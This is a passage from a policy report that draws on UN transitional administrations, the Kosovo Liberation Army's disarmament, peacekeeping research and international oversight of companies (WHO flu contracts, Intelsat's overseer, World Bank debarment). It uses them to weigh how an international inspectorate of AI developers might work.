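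The new government had a seat at the UN, an elected assembly and the legal authority to sign agreements for Cambodia. More than 360,000 refugees had come home. The UN had created a counterpart but had not changed who controlled the soldiers. In 1997, Hun Sen's party overthrew Ranariddh and consolidated its hold on power, according to PA-X, a database of peace agreements.

### Kosovo under UN administration

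In Kosovo the UN led the civil administration itself instead of choosing a government or setting one up in advance. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999 to stop its campaign against the province's Albanian majority. In Resolution 1244 of 10 June, the UN Security Council (1999) demanded that Yugoslav forces leave and provided for an international military force and a UN-led civil administration. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but it also welcomed Yugoslavia's agreement to the force and the administration. Yugoslavia had agreed under bombardment, but its agreement allowed KFOR, the NATO-led force, to enter without a battle.

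The UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) was to carry out basic government functions, keep order, set up a police force, hold elections and gradually hand over to local institutions. It would also "facilitate" talks on Kosovo's final status. The Council reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity and promised Kosovo substantial autonomy, but did not say what the final status should be. The mandate would continue after twelve months unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member could veto a decision to end it. UNMIK was still in Kosovo after the 2008 declaration of independence, on which the International Court of Justice gave its opinion.

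In July 1999 UNMIK's first regulation gave its head all legislative and executive authority, including control of the courts. The Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016), which UNMIK later set up to hear complaints against itself, described the mission as a "surrogate state", but UNMIK took months to function as one. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) had its own provisional government, whose supporters occupied town halls before UN officials arrived. In December its leader, Hashim Thaçi, and his main Albanian rival, Ibrahim Rugova, agreed to dissolve their competing governments and join departments run jointly with the UN. Many Serbs in the north still relied on institutions funded by Belgrade.

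### The KLA's promise to disarm

Under Resolution 1244, the commander of KFOR, British general Mike Jackson, decided how the KLA (UCK in Albanian) had to demilitarise. He needed the KLA's cooperation but did not want to treat it as an equal party. Thaçi therefore offered an undertaking, which Jackson countersigned only to acknowledge receipt, RFE/RL reported. UN Peacemaker's *Undertaking of Demilitarisation and Transformation by the UCK* dates this to 21 June 1999 and also classes it as unilateral. This meant NATO could hold the KLA to written promises without making any itself.

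The undertaking, dated 20 June and issued under the name UCK (1999), contains more detail than the Somali factions' disarmament agreement of 1993. It sets these deadlines from the day of signature:

| Deadline | What the KLA had to do |
|---|---|
| 4 days | Close checkpoints and fighting positions, and mark minefields |
| 7 days | Register weapons stores with KFOR, clear mines and move fighters to assembly areas |
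| 30 days | Store all heavy weapons, explosives and 30 per cent of automatic small arms; send foreign fighters home |
| 60 days | Store 60 per cent of automatic small arms |
| 90 days | Store the rest, and stop wearing uniforms and insignia |

The KLA and KFOR controlled the stores jointly from day 30 to day 90, after which KFOR took over completely. This let the KLA see how the peace was going before it gave up everything. Jackson had the final say on what the text meant, could use force against units that disobeyed, and chaired a joint commission with KLA commanders that investigated violations. In return, the KLA asked the international community to consider giving its members places in the police and administration, and eventually to allow an army like the US National Guard.

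The KLA nearly missed the last deadline because of that request. KFOR was offering a civilian emergency corps, and KLA commanders wanted more weapons for it than Jackson would accept. The Independent reported that two regional commanders were refusing to disarm. Jackson gave the KLA extra time to accept the corps, although his spokesman said the disarmament had finished on schedule, according to RFE/RL (1999). On 20 September he certified that the KLA had complied. The settlement provided for a Kosovo Protection Corps of 5,000 people, many of them former fighters, with 2,000 weapons held in trust and no more than 200 in use at a time.

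How much of its arsenal the KLA gave up is unclear. In September Jackson counted more than 10,000 weapons and nearly 5.5 million rounds of ammunition, Reuters reported. An October assessment put the total at more than 36,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belgrade, KLA Move Forward on Arms Control, Disarmament*. The higher figure probably includes grenades and similar items, because KFOR's accounts listed only 6,831 rifles and 737 machine guns, fewer than one for every two of the KLA's roughly 17,000 members. Yugoslavia called the process a farce and claimed that the KLA was handing in only outdated weapons. In early September peacekeepers found a cache of about 250 Kalashnikovs and 50 machine guns, but their spokesman would not say whose it was, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

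KFOR never had a verified list of the KLA's weapons, so percentages of its "total holdings" were unreliable. The undertaking did more to dissolve the organisation than to remove its guns. The KLA gave up its uniforms, bases and command structure, and no KLA army fought KFOR. But some former members took up arms in southern Serbia in 2000 and in Macedonia in 2001.

### East Timor until independence

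Indonesia had occupied East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, since 1975. On 30 August 1999 nearly four fifths of voters chose independence in a UN-run ballot. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the towns. Under heavy foreign pressure Indonesia let in an Australian-led force in September, and in October its highest assembly accepted the result. Most Indonesian officials had left by then, taking much of the civil service's experience with them.

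In Resolution 1272, adopted later that month, the UN Security Council (1999) spelled out powers it had left partly implicit for Kosovo. It gave the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET) "all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice". UNTAET's head could make new laws and change, suspend or repeal existing ones. The Council authorised up to 8,950 troops and 1,640 police officers. It also stressed the need for UNTAET to consult the East Timorese, but gave them no vote on the administrator's decisions.

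The administrator was Sérgio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian who had briefly run UNMIK. His first regulation also gave him full power to hire and fire civil servants and put Indonesian state property under UNTAET's authority, according to *UN sets up Timor administration* (Lane, 1999). UNTAET also acted for East Timor abroad. In February 2000 it took Indonesia's place in an arrangement with Australia over oil and gas in the sea between East Timor and Australia. In July 2001 it negotiated better terms, which would give East Timor 90 per cent of the revenue from the shared area. Oil companies that had held contracts under the old treaty thus had a public authority to deal with before the state existed.

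The East Timorese soon objected to having so little say. Jarat Chopra, who resigned as head of UNTAET's district administration, described the mission in *The UN's Kingdom of East Timor* (2000) as a monarchy in all but name. Vieira de Mello brought East Timorese into a mixed cabinet in 2000, and after an election in August 2001 they held every cabinet post. The elected assembly wrote a constitution, and voters chose the resistance leader Xanana Gusmão as president. On 20 May 2002 the UN handed sovereignty to the new state, which became a UN member that September.

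East Timor remained unstable after the handover. A smaller UN mission stayed on, but in 2006 the army and police that UNTAET had founded fought each other in the capital. Foreign troops returned, along with a larger UN mission that stayed until 2012. Still, East Timor had a recognised government throughout, which could ask for help and set terms for it.

### Complaints against UN rule

A state that abuses people can face its own courts or an international one. UNMIK gave itself and its staff immunity from Kosovo's courts, and the UN was not a party to any human rights treaty. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case over a boy killed by an unexploded NATO cluster bomb, reasoning that the UN had been responsible for clearing the bombs and was outside the court's jurisdiction. So Kosovo's residents had fewer remedies against their government than people in almost any other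 part of Europe.

The Human Rights Advisory Panel's final report describes how slowly the remedies came. In June 2000 UNMIK created an Ombudsperson who could investigate abuses but not issue binding decisions. In 2004 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, found detentions without independent review, poor access to courts and uninvestigated serious crimes. Officials considered extending the European court's jurisdiction to Kosovo or creating a special human rights court there. UNMIK and UN headquarters chose the weakest option, an advisory panel, which UNMIK set up in 2006. The panel first met in November 2007, more than eight years after the mission began.

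*Human rights panel slams violations by UN mission in Kosovo* (bne IntelliNews, 2016) reports that the panel closed 527 cases and found violations in 83 of the last 88 it considered. UNMIK had barred complaints submitted after 31 March 2010. Many of the cases concerned people who had disappeared or died after the war. Amnesty International's *Kosovo* also concluded that UNMIK had failed to investigate abductions and murders of Kosovo Serbs. Other cases came from Roma families who had fled their homes in 1999 and then lived for years in camps on lead-contaminated ground. *UNMIK and lead-poisoned Roma IDP camps* (Rorke, 2016) reports that the panel asked UNMIK in 2016 to apologise to them and pay compensation. In 2017 the UN announced a voluntary trust fund for their communities, but it did not accept that it owed individual victims anything.

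In its last annual report, the panel called the attempt to hold UNMIK to account a "total failure". Romea.cz's *UN internal human rights oversight body says it failed* reports that the panel apologised to complainants for its part in "this sham". UNMIK's head thanked the panel for its work in "a challenging context" (UNMIK's *SRSG's statement to the press*). Victims could cite the panel's findings, but the panel depended on the mission it was judging for its mandate, its staff and any action on its recommendations. An AI inspectorate with immunity from national courts would need an independent body from the start to hear complaints, such as a developer's complaint that the inspectorate's staff had leaked its trade secrets.

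### When each response worked

The UN could choose among the Congo's rivals because almost all of them still accepted the parliament elected in 1960. Somalia had no such body in 1992. Without a shared procedure for settling the dispute, choosing a government would have made the UN another party to the war. It also helped that no state openly backed Katanga, and that the home state of the company financing it eventually wanted the secession to end. Even so, the UN needed several thousand soldiers to end it.

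Cambodia's council depended on foreign sponsors who had agreed to stop the war and on a rule that let the other parties continue if one walked out. The election could go ahead without the Khmer Rouge because they controlled few voters. But Hun Sen's officials ran most of the polling districts, and UNTAC could hardly have held an election if they had refused to cooperate. A common body representing AI developers could copy this rule, but losing the developer with the most capable models would cause it much more difficulty than losing another.

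Direct UN rule worked best where the previous authorities had left, foreign troops kept order, and everyone knew how it would end. East Timor met all three conditions by late 1999. In Kosovo, Belgrade still had influence in the north, and the Security Council had not agreed whether the territory would become a state. UNMIK could pass laws and run schools, but it could not settle the question of statehood, which divided the people it governed more than any other issue.

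The United States and China have working governments and will not hand their territory to a UN administrator. But they could give an international body particular powers over developers, such as access to laboratories or the right to receive incident reports, much as Cambodia's Supreme National Council delegated control of the election and five ministries to the UN. The body would then do some of a state counterpart's jobs, but only as long as the home state consented.

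## Whether the number of parties affects the outcome

In 1993, fifteen Somali faction leaders promised to disarm and did not. In 1999, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), which had one leader to sign for it, largely kept a similar promise. These two cases cannot show how much the number of parties mattered, or whether an international body needs a single counterpart, because NATO troops were supervising the KLA and its enemy had just withdrawn. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing more than a hundred civil wars.

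### Factions and peace after civil wars

In *International Peacebuilding* (2000), Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis examined 124 civil wars since the Second World War to see whether each country was at peace two years after the fighting ended. Their lenient standard for peace required an end to the war and to serious remaining violence, with no rival authority holding part of the country. Their strict standard also required a minimum of political openness. They expected peace to depend on how hostile the parties were, the country's own capacity to recover and the amount of outside help. Their measures of hostility included the number of factions, the number of deaths and the type of war.

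In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), Gary King and Langche Zeng reprinted one of the main models, which covers 122 of the wars. In this model, going from two factions to three cuts the odds of success by about 60 per cent. If a war with two factions had a 60 per cent chance of ending in a stable peace, the same war with three would have about a 37 per cent chance.

The estimated effect is large but imprecise. The coefficient on the number of factions, which measures the change in the logarithm of the odds, is −1.26 with a standard error of 0.70. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to 0.1, so it just includes zero. Doyle and Sambanis also included a term to allow each additional faction to matter less than the one before. Its coefficient is 0.06, about the size of its standard error, so we cannot tell from the data whether a tenth faction lowers the odds as much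 as a third. The two terms are highly correlated, so their combined effect may be more certain than either estimate suggests.

In *Making War and Building Peace* (2006), Doyle and Sambanis returned to the question with new data on civil wars from 1945 to 1999. According to *Evaluating multilateral interventions*, a later comparison of UN and non-UN operations, they concluded that an operation's effect depends on the conflict it enters, and that enough outside help can make up for deep hostility or weak local institutions. On this view, a mission can still succeed in a war with many factions, but it needs to be larger or better equipped.

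### Counting those who can block a settlement

In *Barriers to Peace in Civil War*, Cunningham counts only veto players, meaning actors strong enough to keep a war going until a settlement satisfies them. A simple tally would count a faction of fifty gunmen and an army of fifty thousand as one party each. He gives several reasons why wars with more veto players should last longer. Fewer settlements are acceptable to everyone, and each party finds it harder to judge the others' strength. Each also has a reason to sign last, when the others will concede most for its agreement, and alliances can shift during the talks.

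The chance that every party accepts a settlement could fall quickly as the number of parties grows. If each party independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting, all would accept 81 per cent of the time with two parties, 66 per cent with four, and only 21 per cent with fifteen. Real parties influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration.

Cunningham first tested the theory in 2006 with monthly data on the parties to civil wars since 1945, and found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of a war. The statistical chapter of his book, which covers more than 200 wars, reports that wars with more veto players are "substantially longer", with some support for the prediction that strong or extreme veto players prolong them. Peace after wars with more veto players is also shorter. These results are stronger than those of Doyle and Sambanis on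 factions, but they measure how long war and peace last rather than whether an international mandate failed, and most of these wars had no UN operation for much of their length.

Causation can also run the other way, because long wars give movements time to split. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement split eight years into its war. Monthly data help because they record when each new party appeared, but they cannot rule out that the same factor both prolonged a war and split the movements fighting it.

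Later work has shifted attention from the number of rebel groups to their strength. In *It Takes Two*, Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) looked at each pairing of a government and a rebel group separately. They argue that strong rebels tend to bring short wars and win concessions, while long wars are often against weak groups in remote areas, which the government cannot catch and has little reason to satisfy. The data supported many of their predictions. So a war against one elusive group could last longer than a war against two powerful ones.

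Not everyone has to sign at once. Desirée Nilsson, in *Partial Peace* (2008), examined settlements from 1989 to 2004 and found that leaving out some rebel groups did not make the signatories less likely to keep the peace with each other. Burundi, one of the two countries whose negotiations Cunningham examines in detail, is an example. Nineteen delegations took part in the talks that led to its peace agreement in 2000, but the two main rebel forces stayed outside and kept fighting. The larger one made peace in 2003 and the other several years later. Many of the nineteen delegations could not have continued the war even if they had wanted to.

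### Why raw comparisons mislead

The UN tends to send peacekeepers where peace is least secure. Suppose 100 countries have just had a civil war. Half are hard cases with a 60 per cent risk of another war, and half are easy ones with a 20 per cent risk. Peacekeepers halve the risk wherever they go, and the UN sends them to 40 of the hard cases and 10 of the easy ones. War then returns in 13 of the 50 countries with peacekeepers and 14 of the 50 without them, so a simple comparison would make the peacekeepers look almost useless.

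Political scientist Page Fortna (2004) noted that earlier studies contradicted one another. To address this, she first examined where peacekeepers go, then compared how long peace lasted with and without them, controlling for measurable differences between the countries. In an interview with Rousbeh Legatis (2011), in *Q&A*, she estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war roughly in half. She said they increase the disadvantages of returning to war and the benefits of peace, and reduce each side's fear of the other's intentions.

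In 2008, Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti used a stricter method, matching each country that received a UN operation with others that had looked similar beforehand but received none. They found that operations sent after a civil war helped to keep the peace, but that operations sent during a war had no discernible effect on it. This difference matters more than the average effect for an international body without a state counterpart, because UNOSOM II was trying to disarm factions that were still fighting.

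Matching and statistical controls can only correct for what researchers have measured. King and Zeng re-examined the 2000 study and found that it had no close comparisons for estimating its main effect, that of large UN operations with both military and civilian tasks. For each of the 122 wars, hypothetically adding or removing such an operation produced a combination of features outside the range of the real cases. When they let the effect of these operations vary with the length of the war, the model fitted the data about as well but gave very different predictions. The estimate for factions also became less certain, with a coefficient of −1.05 and a standard error of 0.90.

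Selection can also make peacekeeping look more effective than it is. *Evaluating multilateral interventions* reports Doyle and Sambanis's finding that operations based on consent made the larger difference. Consent may make an operation more effective, but parties that agree to peacekeepers may already be tired of fighting, and some of them would have kept the peace anyway.

With enough studies available by 2020, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, by Walter, Howard and Fortna, argued that scholars should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and study how, when and why it does. According to Ratner's account of the review, scholars agree that peacekeepers reduce violence against civilians, often substantially. The review does not estimate the effect of having more parties, but it calls for research into the local and international conditions that make operations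 more or less effective, and the number of parties is an obvious candidate.

One objection concerns the measure of success. *Peacekeeping*, an article in a Yale journal, disputes that peacekeepers help the parties reach a lasting settlement. UN troops have been in Cyprus since 1964, and the island still has no settlement. A study that measures success by years without war would count Cyprus as a success for most of that time.

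### Parties that sign and then resist

Even a body that every party has joined must deal with members that break their promises. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), Stephen Stedman uses the term "spoilers" only for those who use violence to undermine a peace. Spoilers may have signed the agreement, as the Khmer Rouge did, or stayed outside it. He classifies them by their goals and matches a strategy to each type.

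| Type | What it wants | Strategy | Stedman's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A fixed demand, such as safety for its followers or a share of power | Meet the demand if the other parties can accept it | RENAMO in Mozambique |
| Greedy | More when the costs and risks are low, less when they are high | Set rules of conduct over a long period, with rewards and punishments | UNITA in Angola; Hun Sen's government in Cambodia |
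| Total | All power, with no possibility of compromise | Defeat it by force, or go ahead without it | The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia; Hutu extremists in Rwanda |

Stedman calls going ahead without a total spoiler the "departing-train" strategy. UNTAC used this strategy when it held Cambodia's election without the Khmer Rouge. Stedman thinks that concessions would have strengthened the Khmer Rouge and that a threat to withdraw would have offered them what they wanted. A greedy spoiler is harder to handle because it may have real fears that deserve an answer but may also treat each concession as a reason to ask for more.

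Stedman's cases give little support to the idea that fewer parties make peace easier. Mozambique and Angola each had a government and one main rebel movement. In Mozambique, the UN met costly demands from RENAMO, which accepted defeat in an election and disarmed. In Angola, UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, rejected the 1992 election result and restarted the war. Stedman estimates that 300,000 people died in it. The UN kept offering Savimbi concessions after the war resumed.

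Rwanda's peace agreement of August 1993 also had two sides, the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front. The Front had insisted on keeping an extremist Hutu party, the CDR, out of the new government, and the agreement had no plan for dealing with it. When President Juvénal Habyarimana delayed carrying out the agreement, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers. The threat put pressure on him, but it also encouraged the extremists, who had not signed the agreement and wanted the UN to leave. Stedman holds the CDR responsible for the genocide that followed.

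Stedman, who had only five cases, all from the 1990s and all with the UN as the main outside power, called his findings provisional. A more basic difficulty is that officials must identify a spoiler's type before its behaviour makes the type obvious. Because a greedy spoiler's aims can grow or shrink, almost any conduct can be labelled greedy afterwards. According to later research summarised in GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a badly designed or imposed process can itself encourage spoiling, as the seat formula in Somalia may have done.

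### Mali and the cost of a single counterpart

Working with a recognised government avoids many of these difficulties, but the operation then depends on that government's goodwill. The Security Council created MINUSMA, its mission in Mali, in 2013, after separatists and jihadists overran the north. In 2015 the government and two coalitions of northern armed groups signed a peace agreement that the mission helped to carry out. Army officers seized power in 2020 and later brought in fighters from Wagner, a Russian military company.

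In May 2023 the UN human rights office reported that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura the year before. The government had refused the mission's investigators access to the village, so they gathered the evidence without going there. On 16 June Mali's foreign minister told the Council that the mission must leave without delay.

Two weeks later the Council voted unanimously to end the mandate. It acted under Chapter VII, yet its president said that keeping peacekeepers in a country without its consent was untenable (United Nations, 2023). A force of more than 10,000 needs airports, fuel and roads, and few governments would leave their soldiers in a country whose army wanted them out. The mission had to start winding down the next day and closed on 31 December (MINUSMA, 2023).

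The main coalition of former rebels had warned that the mission's departure would be a fatal blow to the 2015 agreement. By August its fighters and the army were at war again, and in January 2024 the government formally ended the agreement. The armed groups had wanted the mission to stay but could not keep it, because only the government could give or withdraw host-state consent. Egypt had used the same power in May 1967, when it expelled UN peacekeepers less than three weeks before its war with Israel.

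More counterparts would not necessarily have saved the mission, because when every party's consent is required, each new party can also end the operation. Cambodia's Supreme National Council avoided this problem because its decision rule gave no single party a veto. An AI inspectorate that relied on the American government's permission might lose that permission after one damaging report on the government's own use of AI, even if every developer wanted the inspectors to stay.

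### Parties that are not at war

*Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) points out that studies of how long peace lasts usually include only countries that have had at least one armed conflict. These studies measure renewed fighting, deaths or the length of a war. None of the estimates above measures whether a company admits inspectors or reports an accident, so nobody can use them to calculate how much harder an agreement with five developers would be than one with two. Even for civil wars, some published results weaken or disappear when researchers define the term differently.

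Some of this reasoning applies to developers, which could hold out for better terms or wait for rivals to sign first, as armed groups do. But a faction with enough fighters can wreck a settlement for everyone, whereas a developer that refuses inspection cannot stop inspectors from entering a competitor's laboratory. Its refusal blocks the agreement only if the competitor then refuses too, for fear of losing ground. The relevant number is therefore the number of developers whose refusal would keep others from signing. There may be none if the agreement only requires companies to report accidents, which is a small burden, but if it limits how capable models may become, every developer close to the limit could be one.

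Stedman's definition of a spoiler requires violence, so it does not cover a company that only breaks an agreement, but his questions about motive are still useful. A developer that delays an inspection may fear that its rivals are cheating, in which case inspecting the rivals would help. Or it may want easier terms, in which case a concession would encourage it to delay again.

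## International bodies that bind companies by contract or by approval

Companies have accepted obligations to international bodies for decades. Apart from the European Union, whose law can bind companies directly, these bodies cannot legislate for companies, so they attach conditions to things companies want, such as virus samples, orders from UN agencies or the right to explore the ocean floor. The main arrangements differ in who signs them and what the body can do once they are signed.

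| Arrangement | Who signs | What the company gains | What the body can inspect | Who settles disputes | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza contracts | World Health Organization (WHO) and the company | Virus samples | Nothing, under the model contract | Arbitrators | Left to each contract |
| Satellite oversight (Intelsat) | Oversight body and the company | A privatised satellite system | Only information the company supplies | Arbitrators | None in the contract |
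| WHO prequalification | The company applies to WHO | Sales to UN agencies | Factories and laboratories | WHO | Removal from the list |
| World Bank debarment | Borrowing government and contractor, on the bank's terms | Work that the bank finances | Accounts and records | A sanctions board at the bank | Public exclusion from contracts |
| Seabed exploration | International Seabed Authority and the company, with a sponsoring state | Exclusive right to explore an area | Ships and equipment | A special court chamber or arbitrators | Fines, suspension or termination |

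### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia was refusing to send samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO's laboratory network. Its health minister complained that foreign companies would use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Manufacturers needed such samples because influenza changes constantly and a vaccine must match the strain in circulation. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share viruses and the companies that receive them give something in return.

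WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains that each recipient outside the network must sign a legally binding contract with WHO, which no government signs. A notice with every shipment states this duty, and a public online register tracks where the samples go. Under the model contract, the recipient may normally pass samples on only to others that have signed.

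A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. The other options are to donate or reserve antiviral drugs, or to license technology to manufacturers in developing countries. A footnote in the model contract allows WHO to negotiate a vaccine percentage anywhere from 5 to 20. Because the vaccine pledge is a percentage of current output, WHO should receive doses at the same time as paying customers.

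WHO has counted 15 contracts with vaccine and antiviral makers, two with large makers of diagnostic tests and 76 with universities and other research institutions. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* (2026) puts the total above 100 and says the contracts secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. Research institutions do not have to promise anything, so the number of contracts makes the system look larger than it is, although 29 of the 76 offered a contribution, usually training. Manufacturers that use the laboratory network also make an annual cash payment, which WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the Partnership Contribution. These payments have raised $350 million.

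The model contract provides for binding arbitration, but the parties must agree on its conditions, as well as on liability, termination and the governing law. It gives WHO no right to enter a factory or check production figures. WHO reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years to make sure they would work in an emergency. No company has yet had to deliver pandemic vaccine under one, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009.

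During a pandemic, a government may stop a willing manufacturer from delivering vaccines abroad. The Serum Institute of India had contracted to supply Covax, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, but exports largely stopped for much of 2021 while India vaccinated its own population. An arbitrator could order a company to pay damages for undelivered doses, but could not make a government allow their export.

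A company also does not need to sign if it can do without the samples. Laboratories can build an influenza virus from its published genetic sequence, and the framework's definition of biological materials does not include sequence data. In 2019, WHO's members closed a related gap by amending the framework to require a contract for some indirect uses of the materials too (*Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, 2022).

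WHO's members have tried to extend this exchange to other diseases through the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. According to the Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), negotiators agreed that each participating manufacturer would commit a fixed percentage of its production during a pandemic, but left the details to an annex. KEI's *EB 159* (2026) records that the annex was still unfinished in May 2026, when WHO's director-general urged governments to complete it. In July, the *Statement on PABS Instrument* (2026) from IFPMA, the drug industry's federation, welcomed the extra time for negotiation but complained that countries were moving away from open sharing of pathogens and data.

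### Two satellite companies after privatisation

Governments jointly ran two satellite systems, INTELSAT for communications between countries and Inmarsat for ships. They turned Inmarsat into a private company in 1999 and INTELSAT in 2001. Governments kept a small organisation to oversee each company, because commercial owners might drop unprofitable countries or neglect distress calls at sea. Neither organisation has its own satellites, but each has a contract with its company, called a public services agreement.

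The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which has 149 member states, oversees Intelsat. According to Intelsat's *Request for Commission Action* (2020), the company promised to maintain global coverage, give users fair access and honour favourable contracts, the last of which expired in 2019, with customers that depended on it. In return, it received INTELSAT's satellites and the use of its orbital positions and radio frequencies. Member states transferred the international registrations for the positions and frequencies to the United States and Britain, which license the company to use them.

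The company hardly negotiated these terms. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) says that Conny Kullman signed for both sides, as outgoing head of the intergovernmental organisation and chief executive of the new company. Governments could set the conditions because the company did not yet own anything.

Inmarsat's overseer, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), has a stronger position. The Safety of Life at Sea convention requires large ships on international voyages to carry distress equipment, and the satellite part must use a provider recognised by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. To get and keep recognition, a provider must sign an agreement with IMSO, which monitors the distress service and reports to the shipping agency. The agency can withdraw recognition, and the provider would then lose customers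 who are legally required to buy such a service.

For about two decades this threat was not very credible, because Inmarsat was the only recognised provider and ships had no other satellite service to switch to. Iridium, an American company, began offering one in 2020, and IMSO now oversees China's BeiDou as well. IMSO receives its funding in full at the start of each year, according to ITSO, though it has had to work out how much each operator should pay. IMSO notes that the oversight bodies for Inmarsat, Intelsat and a third operator, Eutelsat, share a history but differ in how they are funded and how they secure compliance.

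### Intelsat's bankruptcy

Intelsat funds its own overseer, ITSO. Their public services agreement leaves the amount to good-faith negotiation between ITSO's director general and Intelsat's chief executive. According to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026), annual funding rose from $1.3 million in 2001 to about $1.8 million in 2019. In July 2019, Intelsat cut the funding drastically without ITSO's agreement. According to Space Intel Report, ITSO began arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce that November and obtained an interim order in March 2020.

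Two months later Intelsat filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States, which halts most proceedings against a debtor while a court supervises its reorganisation. ITSO asked the court to let the arbitration continue, but it never obtained a final award. The case used up ITSO's contingency fund, which had last stood at about $620,000. Some member states sent voluntary contributions of about $111,000 to keep it operating.

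Intelsat might also have dropped the public services agreement altogether. American law allows a bankrupt company to reject an "executory" contract, one under which both sides still have duties to perform. ITSO argues that the agreement is not executory, because ITSO owes Intelsat nothing under it and Intelsat has no right to end it. ITSO also points out that the agreement carries out a treaty to which the United States is a party. No court had to rule on these arguments, because Intelsat kept the agreement.

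Its licences probably gave it a good reason to do so. In 2008 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had made the relevant satellite licences conditional on Intelsat remaining a party to the agreement. ITSO had asked for such conditions and the State Department had supported them. Rejecting the agreement would have put at risk the orbital positions on which much of Intelsat's business depended.

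In November 2020 Intelsat asked the FCC to prepare for ITSO's closure, which it expected member states to vote for in 2021. It offered to accept the duties of global coverage and fair access under the FCC's direct supervision. The company argued that it had always fulfilled these duties and that competition had made a separate overseer unnecessary. It added that several governments, including those of the US and UK, had wanted to close ITSO for nearly a decade. Intelsat's argument had some merit, because the dispute was mainly about money and information rather than countries losing their satellite links, but ITSO's members kept the organisation.

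The FCC (2022) kept the licence conditions when it approved Intelsat's exit from bankruptcy, but refused to settle the funding dispute. It said the conditions ensure that Intelsat remains a party to the agreement and are not an additional way to enforce it. ITSO would have to go back to arbitration, but the contingency fund it would have used to pay for that was empty.

In July 2025 Intelsat agreed to pay ITSO only $850,000 for the coming year, plus $149,000 for a members' assembly, although ITSO's approved budget was $1.355 million. ITSO complains that Intelsat negotiated on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and then missed the first payment. The Luxembourg operator SES took over Intelsat that month and in December agreed to pay $1.2 million a year for three years. ITSO's legal rights had not changed, so the increase was due to the new owner.

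ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) concludes that the organisation could not rely on Intelsat's goodwill. ITSO's agreement with Intelsat contains no penalties and is vague about what information the company must provide. ITSO's director general has suggested financial penalties and faster arbitration, but ITSO cannot amend the agreement without the company's consent.

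Member states did strengthen the treaty with an amendment, in force since 2017, that applies if the company goes bankrupt, gives up the inherited frequencies or misuses them (ITSO, 2025). The United States and Britain may then authorise the use of those frequencies only by operators that have signed a public services agreement, so a successor must accept the obligations too.

### Factory inspections that companies request

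WHO can learn far more about a company that applies for prequalification than about one that signs an influenza contract. It began to prequalify vaccines in 1987 and medicines in 2001, when UN agencies wanted to buy cheap generic drugs for HIV and needed to know which were safe. A manufacturer submits data on its product and pays a fee. WHO's experts review the data and inspect the factory, and WHO publishes a list of the products that pass. UNICEF and other large buyers of medicines for poor countries rely on that list.

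WHO can inspect the factory without a treaty right to enter it, because a company that turns inspectors away does not get its product listed. The inspectors can examine production lines, batch records and the laboratories that tested the drug on volunteers. They return periodically, and the manufacturer has to report important changes in how it makes the product. If the inspectors find faults, the company can reply and propose corrections, but WHO makes the decision.

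In 2004 WHO inspectors found that an outside laboratory had not properly conducted or documented tests on HIV drugs from two Indian companies, Cipla and Ranbaxy. WHO removed the drugs from the list, and Ranbaxy later withdrew its remaining HIV drugs while it repeated the studies. In 2011 WHO removed a five-in-one childhood vaccine made by another Indian company, Panacea Biotec, after an inspection found faults in its quality system. WHO restored the vaccine in 2013, once the company had corrected the faults. Each manufacturer had a strong reason to fix the problems because it could not easily replace the UN's orders.

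Delisting can also hurt patients if there are few other suppliers. WHO then has to weigh the danger of a doubtful product against that of having none. Relief agencies in southern Sudan faced a similar problem, because they could punish the rebels only by stopping food flights. The threat of delisting works best when several manufacturers make the same product.

For vaccines, WHO also depends on the government of the country where the factory is, even though the company deals with WHO directly. WHO considers a vaccine only if that country's regulator meets its standards, because the regulator has to supervise the manufacturer between WHO's visits. China had no prequalified vaccine until 2013, two years after WHO first judged its regulator adequate.

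### Exclusion from World Bank projects

When the World Bank finances a road or power station, the borrowing government hires the builder, and the bank is usually not a party to the contract. But the loan agreement obliges the government to follow the bank's procurement rules, and companies accept those rules when they bid. The rules prohibit fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstructing an investigation, and they allow the bank to inspect a contractor's accounts and records.

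If the bank's investigators find enough evidence, they take it to a separate official, who can suspend the company from new contracts and recommend a penalty. A company that disagrees can go to the Sanctions Board, whose members come from outside the bank's staff. The board asks whether misconduct is more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. The usual penalty is debarment for at least three years, after which the company must also show that it has a satisfactory programme to prevent further misconduct.

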